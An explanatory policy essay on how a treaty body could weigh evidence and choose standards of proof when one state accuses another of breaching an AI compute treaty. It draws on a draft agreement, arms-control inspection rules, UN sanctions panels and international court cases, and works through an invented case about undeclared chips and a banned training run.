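# Evidence for non-compliance findings under AI compute treaties

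## What an AI compute treaty would limit and who would judge a breach

An AI compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit how much computing power ("compute") anyone under their authority may use to train AI systems. No such treaty appears to be in force as of December 2026. If states concluded one, sooner or later one government would accuse another of cheating, as happens in nuclear and chemical arms control, and somebody would have to decide whether the accusation was true. The treaty body is the organisation or council that receives and decides on such accusations.

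The fullest treaty text available is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a research nonprofit that advocates halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

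### Compute, chips and training

Training an AI system takes a very large number of arithmetic operations. A single operation, such as one multiplication, is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Specialists measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, which they write as a power of ten, such as 10^24 (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). FLOP per second is a different measure, which describes the speed of a chip.

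An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of data, then adapt it to particular tasks in post-training. Running the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question, is called inference and does not change the parameters. The draft would cap training but leave inference on existing models legal. Because the same chips can do both, a building full of them does not prove a breach.

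AI chips are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic, and Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. Chips differ in speed, so Scher and colleagues count them in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Chips run faster in coarser formats. The draft therefore counts a training run's total as either the number of operations in the format used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot shrink the official total by switching to coarser arithmetic.

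### US-China diplomacy at the end of 2026

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so a compute treaty would depend first on those two governments. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the technology, which the White House expected to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue was to cover shared testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue met on schedule. EconoTimes'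 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting that year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The pledge covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit training.

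A binding limit looks some way off. The Washington summit closed without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). In Shenzhen, Xi urged safety coordination while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Leaders of other governments called for restraint in the race to superintelligence at the United Nations in September. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

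Washington already restricts China's access to compute through export controls. According to Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence in November was the H200. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The United States makes, interprets and enforces these rules itself, whereas a treaty would bind both sides and give the accused state a hearing before a body it had helped to create.

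### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would regulate training runs by size. The table shows each limit and how long a cluster of 16 H100s would take to reach it. The times assume 8-bit arithmetic with the chips running at half their top speed, which the draft's commentary calls realistic but optimistic.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
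|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | From 7.3 days |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | About 73 days |
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | About 2 years |

The choice of 16 chips comes from a second limit. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the state has declared to the treaty's technical body and opened to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals, and the two years needed for an illegal training run on them is long enough to discourage attempts. But by the same arithmetic, a person with a legal, unmonitored cluster could break the post-training ban in 73 days. That ban exists mainly for models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already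 used more than 10^24 FLOP in training, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Nobody can recall those copies, so the draft tries to stop people from substantially improving them.

The main ceiling is slightly below the training compute of leading models when the draft was published. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe such numbers as guesses that need further study, and they expect them to become outdated because the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year as training methods improve. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, which would be much harder to police with meters and chip counts. Training runs in the monitored band may use only techniques from an approved list.

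States would have to file declarations, which are formal reports to the technical body about their chips, sites and training runs. The first register of large clusters would be due 120 days after the treaty takes effect, with updates at least every 90 days. It would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A training run in the monitored band would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

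An accuser must prove more than the size of a training run. The technical body may authorise exceptions above the ceiling for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, so a run of 2×10^24 FLOP is a breach only if no exception covers it. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body may also change the ceiling immediately for thirty days, so anyone judging the facts must know which limit applied on the day of the run. But the accuser does not have to prove that the government itself did the training, because each state promises not to allow such runs by anyone in its jurisdiction, and to halt and report any it discovers. The accuser does not have to prove motive either, because the draft treats unauthorised training beyond its limits as aimed at superintelligence.

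Other proposals have different aims. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue for constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI that outsiders can verify and audit. Other plans would pool development in a joint international project so that countries stop racing one another. Scher and colleagues include among these the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. The institute's draft is at the strict end of the range, and readers who do not share its view of the danger may find its ceilings far too low. Its procedures for inspections and disputes depend less on that view, because many of them follow the Chemical Weapons Convention and earlier nuclear agreements. States could adopt similar procedures with a higher ceiling.

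### The council and the technical body

Two bodies run the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General with a four-year term, receives declarations, coordinates monitoring and gathers information. The Executive Council sets policy, approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a site where someone suspects a breach) and decides disputes. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may admit others. Either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

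The draft's weak point is its consensus rule. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of every council member, including any member under suspicion. If the United States suspects a site in China, the inspection needs China's consent, and vice versa. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The article on disputes sets no separate voting rule for a finding of non-compliance, which is the formal decision that a state has broken an obligation. But the draft elsewhere requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, so the natural reading is that either founding member could block a finding against itself.

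Scher and colleagues address mistrust differently, by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort with their own intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered. In a dispute between these two founders, each government might in practice judge for itself, relying partly on this shared information. In a dispute about a third country, the council looks much more like a court, provided its two members agree.

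### From a concern to enforcement

A case begins with a concern, which may come from a state's own monitoring, the technical body's analysis or an individual who reports a violation. Under the draft, the concerned state first sends the other government a clarification request, which formally asks about its conduct without accusing it of a breach. It also informs the Director-General and the council. The other state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for an answer, but Scher and colleagues shortened the period because AI work moves quickly.

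Even so, the treaty body would in many cases be investigating a run that had already finished. On the assumptions behind the table, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, before the deadline for acknowledging the question expires.

If the explanation does not settle the matter, the worried state may take it to the council. The council can share what it knows, instruct the technical body to compile documents and hold closed technical sessions. This stage corresponds to a formal inquiry, an investigation that the treaty body opens into a specified possible breach, though the draft has no special name for it. The council may also approve a challenge inspection. The host state must then grant access within 24 hours, during which officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

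After a finding of non-compliance, the council may demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotage by cyberattack to seizing chips and military strikes on the hardware. Except in emergencies, Protective Actions are a last resort, for use after sanctions and similar measures. A state with credible evidence of a dangerous project may also act on its own before any finding, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope that rulings within days will persuade governments to wait for the council to rule. Because military force is a possible consequence, wrongly finding a breach or missing a real one could be grave.

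The material that reaches the treaty body along this path will vary in quality, so it helps to sort claims by the evidence behind them. The categories used here are a working tool and don't come from any treaty text. A measured claim rests on an instrument reading with a stated method and margin of error, such as the power a data centre drew over a month. A documented claim rests on an identified record whose origin investigators can check, such as an invoice for chips. An attributed claim rests on a statement by a source whose identity the treaty body knows, even if the public never learns it. An unresolved suspicion is a concern that nobody has disproved but that no measured, documented or attributed claim yet supports well enough. The draft lets people report violations anonymously, and a tip from someone the treaty body cannot identify counts as a suspicion, however detailed, until a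 reading, a record or a known witness supports it.

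## Splitting an accusation into claims that can be checked

Sorting evidence by quality is of little use until investigators know what each piece is supposed to prove. "State B is cheating" is too vague to test. It becomes testable once the accuser specifies the rule broken, the site, the dates, the amount of compute, who did it, and why State B is responsible for that person or company. In law, the facts that must be proved for a charge to succeed are called its elements. If the evidence for one element fails, the charge fails, however strong the evidence for the others is.

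Researchers who design verification methods also split promises into claims that can be checked. In the Safe AI Forum paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and note that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Amodo, an engineering firm building a pilot verification system, gives an example in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*: that a given set of chips is running only inference and no training. A state can offer such an assurance about hardware it has acknowledged and opened to measurement, but an accusation often concerns unacknowledged hardware, so the accuser must first show that the chips exist.

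### The elements of a breach

The table compares two charges that a state could bring under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Element | Undeclared chips | Illegal training run |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must be in declared facilities | No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP without an exception |
| Site | A place missing from the state's register | Wherever the chips ran, possibly several places |
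| Dates | Any day after the deadline for declaring clusters | The days of the run, and the limit in force then |
| Quantity | More than 16 H100-equivalents | More than 10^24 FLOP in one run |
| Actor | Whoever holds the chips | Whoever carried out the training |
| Jurisdiction | The state where the chips are | The state with authority over whoever did the training |

Under the draft, chips in separate buildings can count as a single cluster. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on a job together. An accuser who points to three small buildings therefore has to prove that the buildings are connected, as well as how many chips they hold.

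Whether a developer used too much compute depends on the kind of training, because the draft sets a lower ceiling for post-training, and that ceiling covers any further training of a model that predates the treaty. The draft gives no rule for when several bursts of training count as one run. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects governments to fight over several points, including how to treat runs spread over several places, and recommends that they agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach.

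Daley also treats a hidden cluster as a problem of detection, and a run divided among firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. In their commentary on banned research, Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs an engineer in another who operates chips in a third, and they want each state to answer for the part done on its territory. Their article on training covers "any entity within its jurisdiction", which leaves room for argument about whether the state in breach is the company's, the engineer's or the one hosting the chips. The accuser should name the state and the basis for holding it responsible.

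A better training method may also let a developer build a more dangerous model within the limit. Daley treats this as a separate problem, since the training run would comply with the rule and still produce the kind of model the rule was meant to prevent. The remedy is to change the limit, because evidence about the model's abilities would not prove that the run was too large.

### An invented case

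The following case is invented. States A and B are rivals, and both have joined a treaty with the draft's rules. State A accuses State B of secretly training a banned model. The treaty body has four items to consider:

- State A's analysts estimate from thermal satellite images that an undeclared building in State B draws 12 MW of power. They explain their method and put the true figure between 9 and 15 MW.
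- A shipping record lists 8,000 H100-class chips sent to a company in State B. It names the carrier, which investigators can ask for its own copy.
- A former contractor at the building, whose identity the treaty body knows, says that a large training run took place there in March.
- State A's government says it has "high confidence" that State B possesses a banned model, and does not explain why.

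| Item | Category | Elements it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power estimate | Measured | Site, dates of the images, rough limit on quantity, jurisdiction | Whether the building contains AI chips |
| Shipping record | Documented | Quantity, date of shipment, recipient, jurisdiction | Whether the chips went to the building |
| Contractor's account | Attributed | Site, month, the fact of training | Total FLOP, type of training, any exception |
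| "High confidence" | Unresolved suspicion | None yet | Who trained the model, where and when |

The power estimate is a measured claim because State A has supplied a method and a margin of error. But many industrial buildings use as much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, identify cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. They also consider satellites reliable for finding facilities above 10 MW, so the invented site, at 12 MW, is only just large enough to be found easily. On their ratio of power to chips, 12 MW would be enough for the whole shipment, which makes the power estimate compatible with the shipment claim but does not show that the chips went to this site.

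Shipping and sales records are usually better evidence of who owns chips than of where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres gives the locations of about 15% of the 20.2 million. In the invented case, the record could even clear State B. If it includes serial numbers, and those numbers appear in State B's register at a declared site, the chips are where they should be.

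The contractor's account links the building to training, which neither the images nor the shipping record can do. But "large" doesn't specify how many FLOP the training used. Investigators would need to ask whether the developer was training a new model or adapting an old one, how many chips it used, and for how long.

The treaty body knows that State A has "high confidence" in its accusation, but not who or what that confidence rests on. It therefore cannot test the claim, even though everybody knows which government made it. Even if State B does have the alleged model, that would not prove a breach, because the model may predate the treaty, in which case using it would be legal.

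Together, the four items suggest that the chips went into the building, ran in March and produced the model, but each of those connections is an inference that needs its own support. For example, the contractor might have seen a legal run on a few machines while the 8,000 chips sat in a warehouse elsewhere.

### Choosing the charge

State A wants to prove that State B trained a banned model, but it would need fewer inferences to show that State B holds undeclared chips. Research on verification often separates these two kinds of claim. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres as separate violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also separates finding chips from checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and its approach to the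 second goal depends on achieving the first.

For the possession charge, the treaty body can check its own files to establish whether State B declared the building. It then needs evidence that more than 16 H100-equivalents are inside. The shipping record lists 500 times that limit, so even if only 1% of the chips reached the building, 80 would be there, five times as many as the rule allows. The charge doesn't depend on what the chips were doing. Inspectors could also supply the missing link between the shipment and the building by going in and counting the chips, provided that nobody has moved them first.

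State B might reply that the company resold the chips in 500 batches of 16, each small enough to stay outside declared facilities. The draft forbids states from breaking up clusters to evade the rule, but proving that offence would require evidence of purpose. State A would do better to show that a large number of the chips are still together.

To prove a training charge, State A would need all or most of this, and would also have to show that the chips did training and not inference, that the work formed one run, that the run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and that no exception applied. State B would also struggle to clear itself. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre documents what its chips did and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. On the draft's assumptions about speed, 8,000 H100s could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a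 half, so State B would have to account for more than 95% of the chips' time that month.

A charge of unauthorised transfer might be easier still, since the treaty body would know whether it had approved the shipment. But the record's date is critical, because a shipment that arrived before the treaty took effect broke no rule. State B would still have had to declare any large cluster by the deadline. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same distinction between new and existing chips when they divide enforcement into three tasks: ensuring that new chips enter monitored facilities, having inspectors find existing chips that remain hidden, and ensuring that monitored facilities follow the rules.

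The easier charges have drawbacks. The draft presumes that illegal training aims at superintelligence, but this presumption doesn't cover holding undeclared chips, so a state that wanted to justify Protective Actions by the chips alone would have to prove their purpose. After a finding about possession, State B could also declare the building and keep the model. Daley warns that a system provides information but no warning if it discovers a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

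State A's best course is therefore to charge possession first and have the treaty body investigate the March run separately. The draft permits challenge inspections on credible information about "dangerous AI activities", a term that covers breaches of the rules on chips, so State A could request one without proving that any training took place. State A has this option only because the draft regulates chips as well as training runs. Daley's example treaty requires both countries to declare large training runs in advance, so it would ban an undeclared run but not necessarily an undeclared stock of chips. Under that treaty, State A would have to prove the run itself, which is harder than proving possession.

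### Intake rules from UN sanctions panels

The UN Security Council uses panels of experts to monitor compliance with its sanctions. The panels investigate and report while governments decide what to do, which resembles the intake stage of a compute treaty. In its latest annual report, which covers October 2024 to February 2026, the Libya panel found continuous breaches of the arms embargo, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). The panel named Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye as the member states in breach and separately identified three people as personally responsible. A compute treaty would need the same separation, since a state can be in breach for failing to stop a company that acted without its knowledge.

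The panels have no single code of evidence. *SBSCs Primer* (2024), a Harvard Law School guide, describes their working methods, including their standards for evidence, as ad hoc and flexible. They visit sites, consult governments, interview alleged violators and review databases and secondary sources. PassBlue (2018) criticised "random interpretations of evidentiary standards" and noted that the Libya group had never had an expert with the necessary training in human rights, although the Council had made human rights abuses a ground for sanctions in 2014. The equivalent mistake under a compute treaty would be to have customs specialists judge an estimate of training FLOP.

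The article *Playing Fair With Sanctions* sets out what fair procedure requires at each stage. At the start of their mandate, experts should adopt standards for collecting, handling and reporting evidence. Before opening an inquiry, they should have credible information that appears to justify it, and they should consider anything that points to innocence. During the inquiry, they should verify the evidence, keep reviewing anything that points to innocence, and give the accused a right of reply.

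A treaty body could turn these requirements into a short routine for the invented case:

1. Record who supplied each item and confirm its origin, for example by asking the carrier for its copy of the shipping record.
2. Attach the item to the elements it supports and seek corroboration from a source that does not depend on it. Two reports based on the same satellite image count as one.
3. Search for innocent explanations, such as a matching entry in the register or a factory in the building.
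4. Put a specific question to State B and file its answer with the evidence.

The question to State B might be whether the building at a particular location contains more than 16 H100-equivalents and, if so, since when. State B can answer that with an inventory or an invitation to visit, whereas it could only deny an accusation of cheating.

People and companies need a chance to reply too. The *Compendium* of a high-level review of UN sanctions noted that those merely named in a panel's report had no recourse, though a mention could damage their reputation and put them in the databases that banks use for screening. Participants in the review disagreed about whether a right of reply should be binding. In the invented case, the company that received the chips could lose suppliers and customers long before the treaty body reached a decision.

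Libya's National Oil Corporation has complained that a Security Council report did not clearly separate preliminary indicators from final conclusions, did not make the level of proof clear, and relied on open-source material without enough supporting data. It also said it had too little opportunity to review some technical and financial information before publication, according to Al Marsad's *NOC Says Security Council Report Contains Data and Methodological Shortcomings*. The corporation has an interest in discrediting the report, but a treaty body could prevent such complaints with little effort by keeping each claim labeled with its category in every later document.

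States can obstruct investigators for political reasons even when the intake rules are good. The UN panel on North Korea disbanded in April 2024 after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. A Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team now reports on violations instead (MLex, *North Korean cyber operations, IT worker activity laid out in monitoring report*, 2025). The draft's consensus rule would expose a compute treaty to the same kind of obstruction.

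## How much proof each decision needs

The evidence against State B in the invented case is probably good enough to justify questioning State B but far too weak to justify a military strike. In law, the standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before somebody may make a given decision. An accusation of cheating leads to several decisions, and each can have its own standard.

Decision theory gives a simple reason to require more proof for actions with graver consequences. A treaty body can err by acting against an innocent state or by missing a real breach. Let W be the harm from wrongly acting, M the harm from missing a breach, and p the probability that the breach happened. The expected harm is (1 − p) × W from acting and p × M from holding back, so acting is better when p is greater than W / (W + M). If a needless inspection did one ninth as much harm as missing a breach,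 the body should inspect at any probability above 10%. If bombing an innocent data centre did nine times as much harm as missing a breach, it should hold back unless the probability is above 90%.

These ratios are invented, and governments would not agree on real ones. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could end humanity. For anyone who shares that belief, M is so large that even weak evidence justifies drastic action. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would want near certainty before taking the same action. If a treaty leaves its standards open, governments will return to their disagreement about how dangerous AI is during a crisis, when they argue over whether the evidence is strong enough.

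### Five standards in rising order

Under the lowest standard in common use, a complaint must be plausible and have some support. Eight UN human rights committees apply a version of this standard when they decide which complaints from individuals to examine. Their rules require a complaint to be "sufficiently substantiated" or not "manifestly ill-founded", and lawyers usually equate both phrases with a prima facie case. On the usual understanding, the committee looks only at the complainant's side and asks whether a violation is plausible. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights uses a similar test. In a ruling in the case-law database of IHRDA, a human rights institute, the Commission explained that preliminary evidence is enough at this stage because it will examine the allegations more rigorously later.

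In practice the UN committees often ask for more. Some weigh the state's official documents against the complaint at this early stage, or reject claims that are plausible but not yet convincing. The Human Rights Committee once rejected a man's claim that he had received no legal assistance after being charged, partly because he supplied no supporting evidence, although his own memory may have been all he had. As many as 65% of registered complaints fail on admissibility, partly because of this requirement. A compute treaty could easily repeat the mistake. In the invented case, State B holds all the records, and the contractor probably could not carry any out of the building.

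"Reasonable grounds" is a higher standard. It usually means that a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, would lead an ordinarily careful person to believe that the event happened, even if other explanations remain possible. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses this standard to decide who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Its member states called for an investigation team in June 2018, and the team started work a year later (OPCW 2020). The investigators tested a range of scenarios against the evidence before they blamed the Syrian air force for the attack on the town of Douma. According to OPCW (2023), reasonable grounds is the usual standard of international fact-finding bodies.

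A finding on reasonable grounds can still be very specific. Investigators of an attack at Kafr Zeita concluded that a helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine about 300 metres from a hospital (OPCW, 2026). They identified the unit that controlled the helicopter and the airbase it left from, and they named 35 injured people.

Such a report carries no penalty by itself. After the team's first findings, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Council told Syria to declare its weapons and production sites properly. When Syria did not, member states suspended some of its rights under the convention, according to Chalmers and Wingo's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban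 Treaty* (2024). Under a compute treaty, technical staff could similarly report findings that meet the reasonable-grounds standard, and governments could decide how to respond.

Courts in ordinary civil cases often use the balance of probabilities, which requires a claim to be more likely true than false. *Annexe 4* (2015), a legal annex on the website of the former Russian oil executive Mikhail Khodorkovsky, argues that international courts generally accept this or a similarly modest standard, even when a party accuses a state of bad faith. The argument served a litigant who wanted a lower standard of proof, and other tribunals have required stronger proof.

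The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission ruled on claims arising from the two countries' war of 1998 to 2000. Because some of the claims were so serious, it required "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning that a claim had to be much more likely true than false, though some doubt could remain. It refused to apply the higher standard used in criminal trials because it was deciding what states owed each other and could not send anyone to prison. A treaty body that judges states would be in much the same position.

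The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, requires the strongest proof for the gravest charges. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain sued Albania after mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British warships. Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but the court held that such a grave charge required more certainty than the evidence provided. In the Bosnian Genocide case of 2007, the court stated the rule more explicitly, requiring "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity.

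But both accused states lost on a lesser charge. The court inferred that Albania must have known about the mines, since it watched that coast closely, and held it responsible for failing to warn ships. Because a state that controls the territory also controls most of the evidence, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial proof, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt. In the Bosnian case, the court found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent it at Srebrenica. For the duty to prevent, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, and did not repeat the words "fully conclusive".

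This is useful for a compute treaty because the draft makes states answer for companies on their territory as well as for themselves. State A may never find an order from State B's government to train a banned model, but it might still be able to prove that a company trained one and that State B failed to stop it.

### Starting an inspection under two existing treaties

Inspectors collect much of the evidence for a finding, so a treaty that required this evidence before letting them in would prevent them from collecting it. The nuclear test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both set a fairly low standard of proof for requesting an inspection, and use votes, deadlines and penalties to discourage bad requests.

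The test-ban treaty has not entered into force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. But its rules are detailed, and the US government explained them in *Article IV*, a commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

| | Nuclear test-ban treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the request | Place, time and likely setting of the event; area to inspect; state to inspect; all data behind the request; result of any prior clarification | State and site to inspect; point of entry; provision in doubt; nature and circumstances of the possible breach; all appropriate information behind the concern |
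| Permitted basis | Treaty monitoring network, a state's own technical monitoring, or both | Any appropriate information |
| Council vote | 30 of 51 members must vote for the inspection | Inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41 members vote against it |
| Time to decide | 96 hours | 12 hours |
| Response to abuse | Council may charge costs, suspend the right to request inspections, or suspend the state from the Council | Council may reject the request, and later consider charging costs |

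Undecided Council members can block an inspection under the test-ban treaty but help one go ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 Council members can prevent an inspection by abstaining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can ask the Director-General for an inspection, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Stopping it takes 31 Council votes, so 11 Council members can let it proceed by abstaining. The Council may stop a request only if it considers it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the requesting state nor the accused state takes part in that decision.

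Test-ban negotiators argued for a long time over these two models. According to FAS, some governments wanted a "red light" system, in which inspections would proceed unless the Council stopped them. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which the Council had to approve each inspection, in some versions by a two-thirds vote. They settled on requiring 30 votes to approve an inspection. Once inspectors have arrived, continuing requires less support. The inspection goes on after their first report unless a majority of the Council votes to end it, and drilling for radioactive samples requires 26 votes.

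The treaty text from the CTBTO, the test-ban organisation, limits the evidence for a request to technical information. If a compute treaty copied this rule, State A could rely on its thermal images but could not base a request on the contractor's account alone. The rule would fit compute treaties poorly because training leaves few signs outside the building, whereas a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive material. A person who worked in the building may be the only source who knows what the chips were doing.

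Asking for an explanation is easier under both the test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the test-ban treaty, the accused state has 48 hours to answer another government's question. If a state requests an inspection, the accused state has 72 hours to answer the Director-General. The Council can consider the inspection request in the meantime, so a slow answer does not delay the vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can also request a special session of all the members if its concern remains unresolved 60 days after it asked the Council for clarification, or sooner if the matter is urgent.

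### Why states rarely use these powers

No government appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The attack on Douma, Syria, in April 2018 was an obvious occasion for one, but the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week later. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one of the targets. The OPCW's investigators took nearly five years, until January 2023, to name the Syrian air force as the attacker. A government that feared an AI project was nearing completion would not wait that long.

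Environmental treaties have a similar record. Many have committees that can examine one state's complaint about another, but *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* (2024) found only three committees that had received any. One dealt with nine cases, another with two and the third with one. Governments see such complaints as hostile and fear a "boomerang effect", in which the accused state retaliates by examining the accuser's conduct. The outcome is also uncertain, since the committees mostly make recommendations. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement left out state-to-state complaints.

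Evidence is another obstacle, because a state can measure pollution that reaches it from a neighbour's factory but will find it hard to document a breach that has no effect on its own territory. When South Africa complained in 2006 that several countries had missed a reporting deadline under the Kyoto Protocol, the committee dismissed most of the complaint, partly because South Africa had not supplied corroborating information. Illegal training would usually be similarly hard to document, because it need not leave any trace in the accuser's country.

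Russia's response to questions about poisonings illustrates the boomerang effect. After the OPCW confirmed that the opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with the nerve agent Novichok, 45 states used the convention's formal procedure to ask Russia for an explanation. Russia disputed the poisoning, circulated previously confidential correspondence and made formal requests of its own, according to Chalmers and Wingo. In 2018, after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England, Britain had used diplomatic channels instead of the formal procedure. It got no satisfactory answer either, and turned to sanctions and expulsions.

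Private questions have worked better in less hostile cases. Britain reported in 2003 that bilateral questions, asked in private, had resolved some of its concerns about chemical declarations. Some governments had corrected their declarations, and others had invited British officials to visit a site. This is a good reason to make clarification requests easy to make and, at first, confidential.

Chalmers and Wingo also cite the US National Academy of Sciences' worry that test-ban members may demand so much evidence for an inspection that they never hold one. That is less likely under the Chemical Weapons Convention because of its "red light" voting rule. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection under it, so a voting rule that favors inspection evidently does not persuade governments to make accusations.

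### The wording of the draft AI agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses three expressions for the evidence behind its main decisions and does not define any of them. Under Article X, a challenge inspection requires "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. Under Article XII, a state may take Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. Article XI applies if the Executive Council "determines" that there was a violation, but it sets no standard of evidence for doing so.

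A lawyer would probably argue that "evidence" must mean more than "information", because otherwise the drafters would have used the same word in both phrases. On that reading, a detailed tip might justify an inspection, while an attack would require material that others could examine. But both phrases use the word "credible", which means worthy of belief and doesn't specify how probable the breach must be. State A could honestly call the contractor credible and still be unsure that the training run was illegal.

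The word "determines" is even vaguer, because it would let the Council make a finding on the balance of probabilities in one case and require conclusive proof in the next. The accused state would not know what it had to rebut, and the losing side could always claim that the Council had adjusted the standard to suit the result.

The consensus rule makes these gaps more serious. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless 31 governments vote to stop it. Their draft instead requires consensus for an inspection to go ahead. A suspected government with a seat on the AI council could therefore block its own inspection, because the draft has no rule requiring members to stand aside in their own cases.

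These rules would make it procedurally harder to inspect a site than to sabotage it. The United States would need credible information and China's agreement to inspect a building in China, but it could sabotage the chips in that building without a prior vote if it judged that it had credible evidence. The draft requires Protective Actions to be necessary and proportionate, but if the Council's later review also needs consensus, the state that acted could block a finding against itself. A government that could not get an inspection might therefore be tempted to go straight to force.

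Excluding the accused state from the decision would not solve the problem while the Council has two members, because the accuser would then approve its own request. A larger Council would help, as would giving each founder a fixed number of inspections that it could use without anyone's approval. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's declared nuclear sites without alleging a breach. If the two founders could use the draft's 20 challenge inspections a year without approval, neither would have to prove much beforehand, and the limited number would discourage them from wasting visits.

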